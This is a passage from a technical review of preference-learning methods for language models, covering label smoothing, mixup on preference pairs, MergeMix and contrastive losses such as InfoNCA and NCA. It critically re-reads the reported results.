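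Over a wider set of 57 comparisons on four data sets, rDPO had a mean win rate of 55.5%, second only to PLC-DPO's 60.5%. Its lead over DPO came entirely from HH-Golden, a version of Anthropic's data in which better answers replace the original chosen ones. It averaged 78.9% on HH-Golden and about 47% on the other three. HH-Golden probably has the most reliable labels of the four, so noise correction is unlikely to explain the gain. If this baseline is Chowdhury's rDPO, a simpler explanation is that its weight never fades to zero, so it keeps pushing the model towards chosen answers long after DPO would have nearly stopped, which helps when those answers are very good.

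These figures, like those of Qu and colleagues, come from developers promoting their own methods, who have less reason to tune the baselines carefully. Li's comparison of 20 DPO variants also includes cDPO and a robust version.

### When smoothing should help

Label smoothing should help only when the labels are noisy and ε is close to the actual flip rate. On unmodified UltraFeedback, nobody knows the flip rate, and much of the disagreement is probably about close pairs, for which a constant ε is the wrong remedy. Label smoothing's loss on that dataset is therefore only weak evidence against it.

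That defence is harder to apply to the tests with deliberate flips. The noise was real and random, as cDPO assumes, and cDPO still did worse than DPO on movie reviews, plans, summaries and dialogue. But if a model learns general patterns, its probabilities already reflect the noise, so its best ε could be much smaller than the flip rate, or zero. Smoothing is more useful when a model trains on the same pairs repeatedly and starts to memorise them. Qu and colleagues and Cho and colleagues both trained for a single pass through the data, which leaves little opportunity for memorisation.

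The result also depends on β. cDPO stops at a fixed margin, which β scales, so halving β lets the language model move twice as far. Furuta and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for both DPO and cDPO on the plans, but raised it to 0.3 for GDPO after testing several values. The large gap they found might have been smaller with a lower β for cDPO.

Smoothing did better when training combined Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which contain conflicting preferences. cDPO's win rates were 72.7% and 72.4%, against 71.6% and 70.3% for DPO, but both differences are within sampling error. The two methods were also close when trained on the original response pairs from three standard data sets, whose soft labels are mostly near 0.5 or above 0.95. On summaries, for instance, cDPO beat the data set's preferred answers 65.8% of the time and DPO 63.0%, a difference too small to count as a gain with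 1,000 prompts.

Label smoothing may work better in separate reward models than in DPO. A reward model only has to judge text, the task at which Furuta and colleagues' smoothed model did best, and limiting its scores does not directly restrict what the language model can write. The rise from 0.78 to 0.87 on movie reviews came from a smoothed reward model. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, *Secrets of RLHF Part II* used the same loss and also found an improvement with noisy preferences.

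## Mixup and the difficulty of blending two preferences

Label smoothing lowers every target by the same amount, while mixup changes the input and the target together. It takes a weighted average of two training examples, averages their labels with the same weights, and trains the model on the result. This is easy with photographs, which a program can average pixel by pixel, but much harder with preference pairs. Words have no average, and every pair has the same label by convention, so averaging two labels gives that same label again.

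### Mixup for images

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, built each training example from two others picked at random:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

If the weight λ is 0.7, mixup blends a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog into one that is 70% cat and 30% dog, and it blends their labels in the same proportions. Mixup draws λ at random from a Beta(α, α) distribution. At α = 1 every weight is equally likely, while a small α produces mostly blends close to one of the originals.

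A network can fit its training images perfectly and still make erratic predictions on blends of them. Mixup trains the network to change its prediction linearly as one image is blended into another, which Zhang and colleagues consider one of the simplest possible behaviors. The table shows some of the error rates they reported, in percent.

| Test | Ordinary training | Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 90 passes through the data | 23.5 | 23.3 |
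| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 200 passes | 23.6 | 22.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 25.6 | 21.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, half the labels randomised | 44.6 | 12.7 |

The last row is the most relevant to noisy preferences. The ordinary network memorised nearly all the random labels, and mixup with strong blending (α = 32) largely prevented this. But the gain on ImageNet was small until training reached 200 passes. Many preference models train for only one pass, which leaves mixup little memorisation to prevent. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) also warns that very long training with mixup is risky.

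Zhang and colleagues also ran an ablation on CIFAR-10. Each figure below is the better result from two settings of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

| What the training blends | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.18 |
| Images and labels | 4.24 |
| Images of the same class only | 5.23 |
| Images of any class, keeping the label of the nearer one | 5.17 |
| Labels and internal features just before the final layer | 5.15 |

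Mixup needed images from different classes, blended labels and blending near the input. When any one of these was missing, it did about as well as ordinary training.

### From pixels to words

Language researchers usually blend the numbers that represent words inside the model, either the input embeddings or the hidden states in later layers. Two texts are hard to align because they differ in length and their important words fall in different places. *Enhancing Cross-lingual Prompting with Dual Prompt Augmentation* (2022) uses classifiers that work by filling in a blank. Blending the hidden state at one text's blank with the state at an ordinary word in another would be meaningless, so the method blends only the top-layer states at the two blanks.

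*MIXPRO* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2023) also uses fill-in-the-blank classifiers. A second language model first rewrites each training text, either keeping its label or reversing it. The method blends the embeddings of the original and the rewrite and runs the classifier on the result. It then blends the hidden states at the two blanks, and blends the labels with the same weight. It also changes the wording of the question from one pass to the next. The table gives average scores on five tasks with 32 training examples each.

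| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No augmentation | 68.02 |
| Plain mixup | 68.25 |
| FlipDA (rewrites, no blending) | 72.54 |
| MIXPRO | 73.10 |

Plain mixup improved scores on four tasks but lowered the score by 8.3 points on the fifth, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to. FlipDA achieved most of MIXPRO's gain without any blending, so the rewrites probably produced most of that gain. Removing the embedding blend from MIXPRO lowered the average score by 2.0 points, mainly because of an 11-point drop on one task, and removing the hidden-state blend lowered it by 1.4.

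### When every label is 1

If a developer blends two preference pairs, each with its chosen response first, both labels are 1, so the blended label is λ + (1 − λ) = 1. Blending the labels therefore changes nothing, and the remaining step, blending the inputs, resembles blending images of the same class, which did not help on CIFAR-10.

A developer can still blend the inputs inside a reward model, just before the linear layer that, in the usual design described by *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), produces the score. The hidden state there is a single list of numbers, whatever the length of the text, which avoids the alignment problem. Write *h<sub>c</sub>* and *h<sub>r</sub>* for the states of the chosen and rejected responses and *w* for the weights of the linear layer. The margin is then *w* · (*h<sub>c</sub>* − *h<sub>r</sub>*). Blending chosen with chosen and rejected with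 rejected simply averages the two margins:

$$\tilde{m} = \lambda m_1 + (1-\lambda)m_2$$

The Bradley-Terry loss is a convex function of the margin, meaning that its curve never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. It follows that

$$L(\tilde m) \le \lambda L(m_1) + (1-\lambda)L(m_2)$$

The blend's loss is never higher than the weighted average of the two pairs' losses. For example, with margins of 3 and −1 and a λ of 0.5, the blended margin is 1 and its loss is 0.31, while the average of the separate losses is 0.68.

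Blending a misranked pair with a correctly ranked one reduces the misranked pair's influence on training. In ordinary training, with the loss averaged over the two pairs, the misranked pair would receive a gradient weight of 0.37 and the other 0.02. In the blend, each receives 0.13. This would soften the effect of a wrong label but also slow the correction of a real mistake by the model.

This blending doesn't limit the model's confidence. If every margin is positive, increasing them all reduces the loss on every blend, as it does on ordinary pairs. Blending also can't make the final layer behave linearly, because that layer is already linear. Blending at the embeddings would give the rest of the network something to learn, but it would also mix two unrelated prompts and their answers, and a preference between such mixtures has no obvious meaning.

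DPO adds a further difficulty because it scores a response by the model's probability of generating it. A model can take a blended embedding as input but can't generate one, since no token in its vocabulary corresponds to the average of two others. A developer could instead average the margins of two pairs, and the inequality above would then apply exactly.

### When the order is random

Randomizing the order of the responses restores the second label. About half of all blends then combine different labels, compared with nine in ten for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

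The simplest case is a pair blended with its own swapped copy. Swapping reverses the sign of the margin, so the blended margin is λ*m* − (1 − λ)*m*, or (2λ − 1)*m*, and the target is λ. The loss is lowest when σ((2λ − 1)*m*) = λ, which gives

$$m^* = \frac{\ln\big(\lambda/(1-\lambda)\big)}{2\lambda-1}$$

The best margin is about 2.75 at λ = 0.9 and approaches 2 as λ nears 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the two copies cancel and the blend has no gradient. Otherwise the best margin is finite, so mixup acts like label smoothing.

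The smoothing is weaker when people disagree. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) analyses a logistic regression whose input is either 1 or −1, with 75% positive labels at 1 and 25% at −1. This is equivalent to one preference pair, shown in both orders, on which three in four annotators agree. The paper proves that mixup's best solution differs from that of ordinary training when every λ is equally likely, but solving for it numerically shows that the difference is tiny. The table extends the calculation to other levels of agreement and adds cDPO for comparison.

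| Annotators who agree | Best *p*, ordinary loss | Best *p*, mixup | Best *p*, cDPO with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.748 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.889 | 0.82 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.972 | 0.90 |

Mixup hardly changes the contested preferences and mainly restrains the unanimous ones. This makes it closer than cDPO to the original purpose of label smoothing, because it limits overconfidence without distorting real disagreement much. However, these figures apply only to a pair blended with copies of itself. For flexible image classifiers, *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) shows that mixup also minimises the ordinary loss under mild conditions, but gives an example where it does not.

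Blending two different pairs has a less welcome effect, because it can push their margins to be equal even if one preference is obvious and the other is slight. Suppose the preferred response comes first in one pair and second in the other, and λ is 0.5. The target is then 0.5, which requires a blended margin of zero. The blended margin is half the difference between the two original margins, so it is zero only when they are equal.

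### Preferences between clips of behaviour

Mixup fits more naturally in simulated control tasks, where a reward model learns from comparisons between short clips of a robot's movement. Each clip is a sequence of numbers for positions and actions, so clips of equal length can be averaged directly. The labels are also numbers. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) describes the standard setup, in which the label is 1 if the first clip is better, 0 if the second is better, and 0.5 for a tie.

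In 2024, Heo and colleagues introduced Mixing Corrupted Preferences (MCP) for this setting. MCP augments the data by blending labelled comparisons, which is meant to make the reward model less sensitive to wrong labels and reduce the amount of feedback it needs.

In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) used MCP as a baseline for TriTrust, their method for learning how far to trust each annotator. They simulated four annotators who labelled separate sets of clips, and averaged the results over ten training runs. In one condition, the fourth annotator answered at random, which would make about an eighth of all labels wrong if the four labelled equally many pairs. On Sweep-Into, a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, every method learned something. But MCP finished below both TriTrust and RIME, a method that filters out suspicious labels,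 as did PEBBLE, the ordinary method without any protection against noise.

In the other condition, the fourth annotator systematically preferred the worse clip. MCP and PEBBLE then had success rates near zero on Sweep-Into, while TriTrust reached about 85%. This is a harsh test for mixup, which can dilute a wrong label but can't reverse it, and Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that MCP was not designed for it. The condition with random answers is fairer, and even there they report no clear advantage for MCP over PEBBLE, though they were promoting a rival method.

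Realistic errors may be even harder to handle. Li, Kethireddy and Das simulated annotators whose mistakes depended on the clips, such as confusing two that looked alike. In most of these settings, RIME did worse than a method with no protection against noise. They did not report results for MCP, but it may have the same weakness, because mixup's success with corrupted image labels was also shown on random errors.

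### MergeMix

The closest approach to preference mixup in language models involves pictures. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MergeMix*, trained models that answer questions about images. Their method replaces parts of an image with parts of another, using the model's attention to decide which regions to keep. The model then scores the same reference answer twice, once with the original image and once with the blended one. The original counts as chosen and the blend as rejected:

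$$L = -\log\sigma\big(s(y|x) - s(y|\tilde{x}) - (1-\lambda)\big)$$

Here *s* is β times the average log-probability per token of the answer *y*, *x* is the original image with its question, and *x̃* is the same question with the blended image. Training adds this loss to ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

The method uses mixup to damage an image, so that the model learns to rely on what it sees. It does not blend answers or labels, or combine two preferences. The weight λ, roughly the share of the original image that survives, sets the target margin, which is larger for heavily altered images than for slightly altered ones. The pseudocode in the appendix subtracts λ instead of 1 − λ, which would reverse this relationship, so it is unclear which version produced the results.

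Jin and colleagues trained LLaVA-7B twice, once with all of its image tokens (the pieces the model divides a picture into) and once with 288. They averaged each model's scores over nine benchmarks.

| Training | LLaVA-7B, all image tokens | LLaVA-7B, 288 image tokens | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 65.57 | 65.57 | 61.19 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.31 | 65.95 | 63.66 |
| With ranking loss and plain mixup | 65.62 | 66.08 | – |
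| With ranking loss and MergeMix | 66.40 | 66.45 | 64.07 |

The paper emphasises gains of 0.83 and 2.88 points over the released models, but most of each gain came from fine-tuning. MergeMix added 0.09, 0.50 and 0.41 points over fine-tuning alone. Of the 0.50-point gain, 0.44 came from one benchmark, VizWiz, which uses photographs and questions from people with visual impairments. For Qwen, the paper lists the gain from fine-tuning as 1.47 points, but its own averages give 2.47, so MergeMix's contribution looks a point larger than it was. The averages have no error bars, and differences this small could easily come from variation between training runs.

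Plain mixup scored below fine-tuning in one setting and slightly above it in the other. In the same paper, plain mixup raised DeiT-Small's image classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 65.8% to 70.0%, and MergeMix raised it to 78.7%. The large classification gains therefore did not carry over to the preference loss.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of blending, because it adds the ranking loss and the blended images together and compares the result with fine-tuning. A proper control would keep the ranking loss and damage the rejected image in some other way, such as blurring it.

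Jin and colleagues also measured calibration, which mixup might be expected to improve. With all image tokens, MergeMix reduced the calibration error on GQA, a set of questions about visual scenes, from 8.5 to 6.5 points. It increased the error on science questions from 21.7 to 23.7 and made almost no difference on two other benchmarks.

### The missing experiment

No published work appears to have tested mixup, meaning the blending of examples and their labels, on a language-only reward model or on DPO. Several methods have similar names but do something else. LM-mixup has a language model merge several texts into a new one instead of averaging them. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) combines preference data from two sources, responses written by the model in training and responses from elsewhere, but leaves each pair intact. Mix-DPO, from *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025), trains a mixture of several models or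 output layers, each of which can specialise in a different kind of preference.

*Limited Preference Data?* (2025) comes closer. It creates synthetic preference pairs directly in a language model's embedding space, which avoids generating and labelling more text. A reward model can evidently learn from embeddings that have no corresponding written text, which removes one practical objection to mixup. A direct test would take little compute. Researchers could train the same reward model with and without blended final states, putting the responses in random order so that the labels differ. Comparing these with a label-smoothed model would show whether blending adds anything beyond label smoothing.

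## Contrastive objectives, from image representations to ranked responses

A contrastive objective trains the model to tell examples apart, whereas mixup merges them. Preference learning already does this with every pair of responses. Techniques from vision could still extend it by comparing a response with many alternatives instead of one, and by comparing the responses' internal representations as well as their scores.

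### Three meanings of "contrastive"

In contrastive representation learning, a network turns each item into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for matching items more similar and the others less similar. SimCLR and MoCo, both published in 2020, match two altered copies of the same photograph. CLIP (2021) matches photographs with their captions. This use of "contrastive" comes mainly from vision, where Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun trained image representations this way in 2006.

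Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced noise-contrastive estimation in 2010 as a statistical method for learning a probability distribution. The model learns to distinguish real data from artificial noise, which avoids calculating the enormous sum needed to make its probabilities add up to one. They applied it to the statistics of natural images, but the method is not specific to images. Language researchers used the idea years before SimCLR. In 2013, word2vec learned representations of words by distinguishing a word's real neighbours from words drawn at random.

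Preference learning is contrastive in the sense that it raises the score of a preferred response relative to that of a rejected one. Its standard loss comes from the 1952 Bradley-Terry model, not from computer vision.

In 2018, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced InfoNCE, a loss that uses noise-contrastive estimation to learn representations, and tested it on speech, images, text and simulated control tasks. Vision researchers popularized it and found that it works better with many negatives, the non-matching items in each comparison.

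### From InfoNCE to InfoNCA

InfoNCE asks which of *K* candidates matches an item *x*. If *y*<sub>1</sub> is the match, *s* measures similarity and τ is a temperature, the loss is

$$L_{InfoNCE} = -\log\frac{\exp\big(s(x,y_1)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(s(x,y_j)/\tau\big)}$$

This is ordinary cross-entropy with *K* classes. With two candidates it becomes −log σ((*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>)/τ), the Bradley-Terry loss with a temperature.

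One argument for using many negatives comes from information theory. Log *K* minus the average loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between *x* and its match, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The loss is never negative, so the bound can't exceed log *K*, which is 0.69 with a single negative and about 11 with the 65,536 that MoCo stores. A large set is also more likely to include negatives that closely resemble the match.

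Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, adapted InfoNCE to language models under the name InfoNCA. Their data contain *K* responses to each prompt, each with a numerical reward *r<sub>i</sub>*. Imagine that the ideal model π\* wrote one of the responses and the reference model wrote the rest. By Bayes' rule, the probability that response *i* is the ideal model's is proportional to π\*(*y<sub>i</sub>*|*x*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y<sub>i</sub>*|*x*). From the derivation of DPO, this ratio equals exp(*r<sub>i</sub>*/α)/*Z*(*x*), where α is the price of moving away from the reference model. *Z*(*x*) cancels, as it does in DPO, which leaves a target for each response:

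$$q_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_{j} e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

The language model makes its own prediction in the same way, using the DPO score *s<sub>i</sub>*, which is β times the log-ratio of model to reference probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}, \qquad L_{InfoNCA} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i\log p_i$$

Suppose four responses have rewards of 9, 7, 6 and 4. With α = 1, their targets are about 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.01. As α approaches zero, the best response's target approaches 1 and the others approach 0. In this limit, with only two responses, the loss reduces to −log σ(*s<sub>c</sub>* − *s<sub>r</sub>*), so DPO is a special case of InfoNCA.

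In practice, the soft targets were close to hard labels. Chen and colleagues used a default α of 0.01 with rewards on a scale from 0 to 10. At that setting, if the best response led by half a point, its target was *e*<sup>50</sup> times as large as the runner-up's. Except where rewards tied, the model was therefore trained to pick the single best of four responses.

The loss pushes each score by *q<sub>i</sub>* − *p<sub>i</sub>*. With four responses and one clear winner, at the start of training it pushes the winner's score up by 0.75 and each of the others down by 0.25.

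### Why the chosen response can become less likely

DPO and InfoNCA depend only on differences between scores, so the margin can grow while both responses become less likely. For example, scores of 1 and −1 give the same loss as scores of −3 and −5, because the margin is 2 in both cases. Experiments in *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirm that the lost probability shifts to responses outside the data.

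The DPO loss pushes the chosen response up with the same weight as it pushes the rejected one down. The chosen response can still become less likely because the same parameters produce both. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Unintentional Unalignment* with training runs that each used a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely.

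A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose it represents each token by one number: −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". A token's raw score is its number times the model's internal state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves that state in the direction of −1 minus −2, which is +1. Each raw score then changes in proportion to its token's number, so "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both.

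Razin and colleagues call the effect catastrophic when probability moves to much worse answers and benign when it moves to equally good ones. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", its probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes".

For longer responses, they predict the effect from the similarity of the two responses inside the model. If *H<sub>c</sub>* and *H<sub>r</sub>* are the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and rejected responses, their score is

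$$\text{CHES} = H_c\cdot H_r - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

A higher score means the two responses are more similar and there is a greater risk that the chosen one's probability will fall during training. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented this drop, and worked better than adding a supervised term that directly raises the chosen response's probability.

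In a large data set, training on one pair may also lower the probability of another pair's chosen response, because the effects can spill over to other responses. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one step of training on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one, as expected, but it also raised the probability of responses with a similar meaning.

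*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. It proves that minimizing the DPO loss also solves a version of the optimization problem in which the penalty covers only the responses in the data. Each of those responses contributes a penalty proportional to *t* log *t*, where *t* is the ratio of its new probability to its old one. This penalty is lowest at *t* = 1/*e*, not at *t* = 1. Under mild conditions, the best solution to that version cuts the probability of every response in the data to at most 37% of its original value.

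Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses a penalty of (log *t*)²/2, which is lowest when the probability has not changed. They describe its performance as competitive with DPO's, so preventing the fall in probability does not necessarily produce a better model. *DPO-Shift* (2025) multiplies the rejected response's score by a factor between 0 and 1, which reduces the downward push.

### How NCA anchors each score

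Chen and colleagues' remedy, NCA, goes back to the older noise-contrastive estimation. It considers one response at a time and asks whether the ideal model or the reference model wrote it. The loss is

$$L_{NCA} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[q_i\log\sigma(s_i)+\frac{1}{K}\log\sigma(-s_i)\right]$$

The first term raises a response's score and the second lowers it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the score at which they balance:

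$$s_i^* = \log(K q_i)$$

A response with an above-average share of the target should therefore become more likely than it was under the reference model, and one with a below-average share should become less likely. DPO does not fix whether an individual response becomes more or less likely relative to the reference model.

For a preference pair, the chosen response's target score is log 2, or about 0.69, while the rejected response's score has no lower limit. The push on the chosen response is 1 − 1.5σ(*s<sub>c</sub>*), which starts at 0.25, reaches zero at the target and turns negative above it.

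NCA differs most clearly from DPO when the scores of both responses have already fallen. Suppose the chosen response scores −1 and the rejected one −3. The margin is already 2, so DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with a weight of only 0.12. NCA mainly pushes the chosen response up, with a weight of 0.60, and pushes the rejected one down with a weight of 0.02.

### What the experiments found

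Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, which has four scored responses per prompt. They compared their methods with DPO on one pair per prompt and with two versions of DPO that used all four responses. MT-bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions that GPT-4 marks out of ten. AlpacaEval here is the original version, which has weaker comparison answers than AlpacaEval 2. The last column shows how people judged each model's answers against those of ordinary DPO.

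| Method | MT-bench | AlpacaEval | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 6.45 | 85.20 | – |
| DPO, one pair | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO, best response against each of the others | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that their losses make better use of the additional responses than DPO does. The MT-bench scores support this, but the human comparisons don't, since DPO with three pairs per prompt won 58.1% of them, a rate between those of InfoNCA and NCA. The 80 two-turn questions give 160 judgments, so the 95% interval for that win rate is about ±8 points even if the two turns are treated as independent. The AlpacaEval differences between the trained models are also within sampling error.

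The effects on reasoning are much larger. The training data were UltraInteract, a set of preference pairs for reasoning problems. Because the data came in pairs, InfoNCA was identical to DPO, and only NCA differed. The scores are averages over eight tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning.

| Starting model | SFT | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

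With the smaller model, NCA led DPO by ten points, and nearly all of that lead came from three sets of school-level word problems. On one of them, SVAMP, NCA scored 65.3 and DPO scored 34.1. With the larger model, NCA mostly avoided damage that DPO caused.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the probability of the chosen response, which rose with NCA and fell with DPO. In mathematics the chosen response is often the correct solution, so lowering its probability is undesirable. But part of the smaller model's gain may come from imitating the chosen solutions. Chen and colleagues had already fine-tuned the larger model, but not the smaller one, on UltraInteract's chosen solutions, and NCA added only 1.6 points to the larger model's SFT score. A DPO run with an added supervised term would have helped to separate the two explanations. The experiment also used β = 0.1 for both losses, without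 tuning it separately for each.

An accidental replication gives some idea of how much tuning and chance can matter. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, interpret DPO as maximising an estimate of mutual information. They argue that the estimate is unstable with only one negative, substitute a steadier estimator and arrive at a loss they call MIO. Written in the notation used here, it is

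$$L_{MIO} = -\log\sigma(s_c)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-s_c)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-s_r)$$

This is exactly the pairwise NCA loss. Lv and colleagues nevertheless list NCA and MIO as separate methods, with both models trained from Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. On GSM8K, MIO scored 40.2, NCA 37.7 and DPO 36.5. On AQuA-RAT, a set of five-option algebra questions, MIO scored 24.8 and NCA 18.5, both close to the 20 expected from guessing.

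The gaps between MIO and NCA may come from β but can't come from the loss. The main MIO formula has no β, which is equivalent to β = 1, while the β search for NCA stopped at 0.15. Both gaps are also within sampling error. NCA led DPO on GSM8K by only 1.2 points in this comparison, so its large advantage did not reappear when the training data were general chat.

### What counts as a negative

SimCLR uses the other images in a batch as negatives, so they need no labels. A batch of 4,096 photographs, with two altered copies of each, gives every copy 8,190 negatives, and a bigger batch gives more. If the photographs came equally from 1,000 classes, only about eight of those negatives would show the same kind of object as the copy.

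In DPO, each pair has its own loss with one negative, so a bigger batch averages the loss over more pairs without adding negatives to any of them. Adding negatives means collecting more responses to the same prompt, because *Z*(*x*) cancels only between responses to the same prompt, and every response has to be written and scored.

A developer could use responses to other prompts in the batch as negatives, as SimCLR uses other photographs. Feng, Rawal and colleagues (2025) tried this on Wikipedia text in *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They trained OpenLlama-3B to prefer the real continuation of an article to four continuations taken from elsewhere in the batch. A judge preferred its writing to the real text 45.5% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a model given only further next-word training. The improvement the paper reports came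 from averaging the two models' parameters, with 90% of the weight on the next-word model, which gave 53.8%. The contrastive model did better on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles real text overall. Continuations from other articles are probably too easy to reject on topic alone.

Responses to the same prompt have the opposite problem, since a rejected response can be good. In one UltraFeedback example, both responses correctly answer that it is "not possible to tell" whether police blocked a crosswalk. GPT-4 scored them 8.0 and 7.5, but DPO still treats the second as something to avoid. Adding more responses to each prompt can make this worse, because with hard targets InfoNCA pushes down every response except the winner. A larger α would spread the target among the good responses.

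### How many rejected responses

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the number of responses by keeping the best one and varying how many others they used. The average score across InfoNCA and NCA on both benchmarks, with MT-bench rescaled to 100 points, was 81.9 with two responses, 82.4 with three and 83.5 with four. The trend matches the experience in vision, but the gain is small and uneven, as InfoNCA's AlpacaEval score dipped at three responses before rising at four.

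Larger sets of responses show little further benefit. *HPS* (2025), which emphasises hard rejected responses, used 5, 20, 50 and 100 responses per prompt. Text quality scores stayed about the same for both HPS and its DPO baseline. One measure of the reward margin rose to 2.04 with HPS at 100 responses, compared with −0.46 for the baseline, so the model separated good and bad responses better without writing noticeably better ones. In *PerPO* (2025), which trains models that read images, performance improved as the number of samples rose from 2 to 20, but the gains levelled off. The paper attributes this to a lack of diversity among the negative samples.

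Recommender systems are closer to the vision setting because a catalogue supplies many items that a user did not choose, but *DynamicPO* (2026) found that more negatives could still hurt. DMPO, an extension of DPO, scored 0.622 with one negative, 0.633 with three and 0.585 with fifteen. Another extension, MPPO, peaked at 0.692 with five and fell to 0.665 with nineteen, while a third, S-DPO, stayed stable. *DynamicPO* argues that easy negatives come to outweigh the few informative ones in the update.

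*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a language model with about 300 billion parameters, found that repeating prompts to make more pairs did not necessarily improve DPO.

### How bad the rejected response should be

Vision researchers often look for hard negatives, non-matching examples that closely resemble the match. The equivalent in preference learning is a rejected response almost as good as the chosen one. To test this, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations of them. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three training runs. The starting model scored 12.7.

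| Chosen | Rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, changing the rejected response moved the win rate by at most 2.9 points, while changing the chosen one moved it by 10.7. Using the hardest negatives as rejected responses gave no advantage on either data set, and using the worst responses worked slightly better.

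Pan and colleagues also trained the model to imitate the best UltraFeedback responses, without using the rejected ones. It scored 35.8, almost as high as the best DPO model, so imitation accounted for nearly all of the improvement on this benchmark. The rejected responses seem to have contributed more on TruthfulQA, where the best DPO model scored 62.2 and the imitation model 57.1.

Who wrote the rejected response may matter more than how bad it is. When the model's own answers replaced 10% of the rejected responses, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4, although the average quality of the chosen responses did not change. A model can benefit from learning to avoid mistakes it is likely to make, but it might never have written another model's bad answer anyway. When the chosen responses were poor, the same replacement raised the win rate by only 1.9 points.

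*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sorted the responses to each prompt into seven positions by reward and built 21 data sets, one for each pair of positions. Rejected responses worked best when their reward was two standard deviations below the prompt's average, far from the near-misses that vision researchers look for. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of five responses is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of a hundred about 2.5. Always rejecting the worst response would therefore select responses below the best level as the number of samples grows.

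*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the two halves of the DPO update. Lowering the probability of rejected responses had no clear effect on the model's behaviour on prompts like those in training, but later in training it affected behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. Its effect on win rates was ambiguous.

### Contrast inside a reward model

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, brought contrastive representation learning into a reward model. They had noticed that a Llama 2 reward model represented chosen and rejected responses very similarly. They therefore added a contrastive term to the Bradley-Terry loss:

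$$L = L_{BT} + \beta L_{contrastive}$$

Here β is the weight of the extra term. One version uses SimCSE, a method for learning sentence representations. The reward model processes each response twice while dropout randomly switches off 5% of its internal signals, giving two slightly different representations. InfoNCE then pulls these two together and pushes the other responses in the batch away. Another version uses SwAV, a vision method that assigns representations to clusters and trains the model to predict the cluster of one copy of an input from the other copy. Wang and colleagues tried each method on the responses themselves and on the difference between the chosen and rejected representations.

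The SimCSE term does not use the preference labels. It pushes a chosen response away from other chosen responses as well as from rejected ones, so it spreads the representations out without indicating which direction is better. It also uses very few negatives by the standards of vision. A batch of 16 pairs contains 32 responses, so each has at most 31 negatives.

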